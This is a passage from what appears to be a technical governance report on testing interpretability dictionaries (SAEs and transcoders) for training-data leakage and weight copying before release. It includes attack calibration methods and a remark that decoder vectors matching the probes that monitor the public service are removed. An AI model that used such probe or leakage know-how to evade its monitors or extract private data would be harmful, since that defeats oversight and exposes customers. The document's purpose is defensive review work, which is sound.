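If an attack finds nothing, the dictionary may leak nothing or the attack may be too weak. The Board's draft guidelines call for testing but don't explain how to tell which is true. Brännvall and colleagues argue that a leakage test should come with a detection limit, as a laboratory test for drug residues in meat does. This limit is the smallest leak that the test would find in, say, 95% of attempts.

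Their worked example also applies to a dictionary. Suppose the reviewers test 1,000 training passages with an attack that flags any passage the SAE reconstructs suspiciously well. The attack wrongly flags one in a thousand passages that were not in the training text, so they should expect one flag even if nothing leaked. Chance alone would produce three or more flags in 8% of such tests and four or more in 1.9%, so the reviewers need at least four flags to say, by the usual 5% standard, that the dictionary leaks.

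To get four or more flags in 95% of tests, the average chance of a flag has to be 0.77% per passage. Let π be the share of passages that leaked, r the chance that the attack flags a leaked passage (its sensitivity), and f the chance that it flags any other. Then

0.0077 = πr + (1 − π)f

π = (0.0077 − f) / (r − f)

With f = 0.001 and a perfect attack (r = 1), the detection limit is 0.67%, or about seven passages. With r = 0.1, it rises to 6.8%. Reviewers can't know the detection limit without knowing r, which they can measure only on a known leak.

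#### Planting a leak in the rehearsal

The rehearsal on an open model such as Kimi K2 is a good place to create one:

1. The reviewers have a language model write 14,000 invented customer messages of about 100 tokens each and set 10,000 of them aside.
2. They divide the other 4,000 into four groups and mix them into the training text. Messages in the first group appear once, and those in the other groups appear 10, 100 and 1,000 times. Together they make up under 4% of the 3 billion tokens.
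3. They train the dictionary with the code and settings planned for the closed model.
4. They adjust the attack until it flags 10 of the 10,000 messages they set aside, which gives f = 0.001.
5. They count how many messages it flags in each planted group.

The results might look like this, with invented counts and the detection limit for a test on 1,000 passages:

| Times in the training text | Flagged out of 1,000 | Sensitivity | Detection limit |
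|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1% | None |
| 10 | 4 | 0.4% | None |
| 100 | 120 | 12% | 5.6% of passages |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 0.75% of passages |

With these counts, the attack would be useless for messages that appear once, because it flags them no more often than unseen messages. It flags messages that appear ten times slightly more often than chance. But even if every passage in the real test had leaked to this degree, the reviewers would expect only four flags, and the count would reach their threshold of four 57% of the time.

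A larger test helps with the second group. With 100,000 passages, the reviewers need 118 flags and could detect this weaker leak if it affected about 12% of the passages. At 500 tokens each, the passages take one eight-GPU node an hour to process and cost about $24. The reviewers would also need many more held-back messages to measure f accurately. With only 1,000 held-back messages, Brännvall and colleagues calculate that the number of flags needed in their example rises from four to seven and the detection limit from 0.67% to 1.2%.

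For messages that appear only once, the reviewers need a better attack. LiRA compares the model with reference models, and its results depend on how many there are. Brännvall and colleagues report that on one set of images it identified 12.9% of the training records with 64 reference models, and 9.2% or 2.7% with eight, depending on how they estimated the spread of the models' scores. If a reference dictionary costs about $450 to train, 64 of them cost about $29,000, many times more than the dictionary under review. That could be worth paying if the dictionary was trained on customers' conversations, but not if it was trained on public web pages.

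Planting leaks of several strengths also shows whether the measured risk follows the size of the leak. Anonymeter, a tool for checking synthetic data, passed most checks of this kind, but on two of the datasets the risk measured by one of its three attacks didn't follow the planted leak.

The closed model may still behave differently from the open one, so the reviewers should also plant some of the invented messages in the real run, since leaking them would harm nobody. If the attack misses these, its failure to find real customers' messages is weak evidence that those messages are safe. The reviewers should also report results separately for the passages most at risk, such as those that activate rare latents. In one case that Brännvall and colleagues cite, an attack identified the most exposed record 99.9% of the time but only 4% of the records overall.

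#### Planting a copied weight

The same approach gives a detection limit for the weight comparison. The reviewers replace some decoder vectors in the rehearsal dictionary with the open model's own weight vectors, blurred by different amounts of random noise. If the noise is s times as long as the weight vector and points in an unrelated direction, the cosine similarity between the copy and the original is

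1 / √(1 + s²)

A test that flags similarities above 0.9 finds copies of a weight vector with noise up to 48% of the vector's length and misses noisier ones. When the noise is as long as the vector (s = 1), the similarity is 0.71, so the test misses the copy even though half of its squared length comes from the weight. Lowering the threshold catches more copies, and the rehearsal shows how many latents that aren't copies it also flags. The test also misses a weight vector that training has spread over several latents, and the report should mention that.

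#### Using the result

The reviewers have to set the largest acceptable leak before they see any results. A cautious rule passes a dictionary only if the 95% upper bound on its leak rate is below that limit. Suppose the limit is 0.5% of passages and the attack used in the test detects 90% of leaks. With one flag in 1,000 passages, the upper bound is about 0.41%, and the dictionary passes. With two flags it is about 0.59%, and the dictionary fails. But a dictionary that leaks nothing would still get two or more false flags 26% of the time, so the reviewers can treat two or three flags as a reason to run a larger test instead of refusing release. Banking supervisors use a similar middle zone when they check banks' risk models.

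The final report should describe the assumed attacker, the detection limit, the results with their uncertainty, and every earlier attempt, including failed ones. It should also name the events that would trigger a new review, such as a stronger attack. The provider must finish the tests before it deletes the training text and any saved activations, because nobody can repeat the comparison afterwards.

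### When outsiders supply the code

*Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) showed that training code from an outsider can hide data in a model's parameters. A dictionary that scores well on the researcher's quality measures may therefore still contain hidden data. Four safeguards reduce this risk.

The most effective approach is for the provider to write the training code. Methods for training SAEs are public, so the provider can publish its code, and the researcher can rehearse with it on an open model. She can't freely try new training methods, although the provider's engineers could implement one from her description.

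The provider can also offer a short list of permitted settings, kept in a file that only its staff can edit, as in SACRO-ML. Four widths, three sparsity levels and five learning rates give 60 combinations, which is enough for most projects. The researcher can still choose the text, but otherwise has little influence over individual trained parameters.

Then the provider's program rounds the finished parameters to 8 bits. This halves the space in which other data could be hidden and reduces accuracy only slightly. Finally, the export budget limits the total size of the files.

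If a researcher needs to run her own code to answer her question, the dictionary can stay inside the boundary while she takes out a few pages of results that a reviewer can read.

### Releasing one SAE from a middle layer

Suppose a university researcher wants to know how the example model represents legal concepts, and whether the next version will represent them differently. She asks for an SAE with 131,072 latents on the residual stream halfway through the model, trained on 3 billion tokens of public text. She can answer her first question with labels and a query service. To answer the second, she wants to compare the two versions' vectors, so she requests the full file.

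The file takes 1.9 GB at 8 bits, and the next version will need as much. Both would exceed a 1 GB budget. The reviewers can raise the limit to 4 GB for this project, since each file would take about nine hours to export at 5 GB a day. If they refuse, she can reduce each version to 32,768 latents, which brings the pair to just under 1 GB, but she would probably lose some of the rarer legal concepts.

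The dictionary file is 0.19% of the size of the model's 8-bit weights. Comparing all its decoder vectors with the model's weights takes one GPU less than four hours. The second half of the model serves as the baseline, as in the recovery test. If 45 latents exceed the threshold, the reviewers remove them, which removes 0.03% of her dictionary. They also rotate both versions with the same secret matrix, since different rotations would make her comparison impossible.

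The length of the vectors reveals the model's hidden width of 7,168. The provider can pad the vectors to hide it, or decide that one researcher under contract may know it.

The reviewers compare the decoder vectors with the probes that monitor the public service and remove any vector that closely matches a probe. They also withhold labels for features related to weapons and pathogens, though the researcher can ask to read these on site.

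*Private text.* The training text and the example passages are public, so the reviewers can skip the expensive attacks.

If the tests show no other problem, the provider should send her the file, let her run queries, and publish the remaining labels with their passages. It should not publish the vectors yet, because it could never take them back and other readers would gain little without activations to use them with. The recovery experiment on open models, described in the section on weights, would be a good reason to reconsider.

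The decision would change if she had asked for training on customers' conversations. The reviewers would then need to run the attacks and report a detection limit for messages that appear only a few times in the training data. If the rehearsal showed that they couldn't detect such leaks, the dictionary should be kept inside and her queries run there.

### Releasing transcoders for every layer

A second researcher wants to trace how the model works through legal problems. She asks for a transcoder with 131,072 latents at each of the 60 layers.

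The reviewers don't need to run an attack before refusing to export these files, because the full set would be an approximate copy of all the MLP layers (see the section on transcoders). Rounding and rotation don't help, because the copy would still work as long as every file used the same rotation. A contract isn't enough either, because a single break-in at the researcher's university would release the whole set.

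The project can still go ahead if the transcoders stay on the provider's systems. Training the 60 transcoders costs about $27,000, at $450 each. A single pass of the text through the model could supply the training data for all of them and would add $1,440, so the two sides need to agree on who pays. The researcher submits prompts, and the provider's software returns a graph of latents and connections for each one. The graphs for a 500-prompt study take up about 180 MB. The provider labels only the latents that appear in her graphs, rather than all 7.9 million.

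The release of graphs also needs a limit, because their connections come partly from the transcoders' vectors. The 500 graphs contain about 15 million connection values, so they can't be a copy of the transcoders, which contain 113 billion numbers. The reviewers would set one limit for all researchers combined and check the labels as they did for the SAE.

If she later needs one transcoder as a file, she can request it separately, and the reviewers would count it together with the layers that other researchers already hold.
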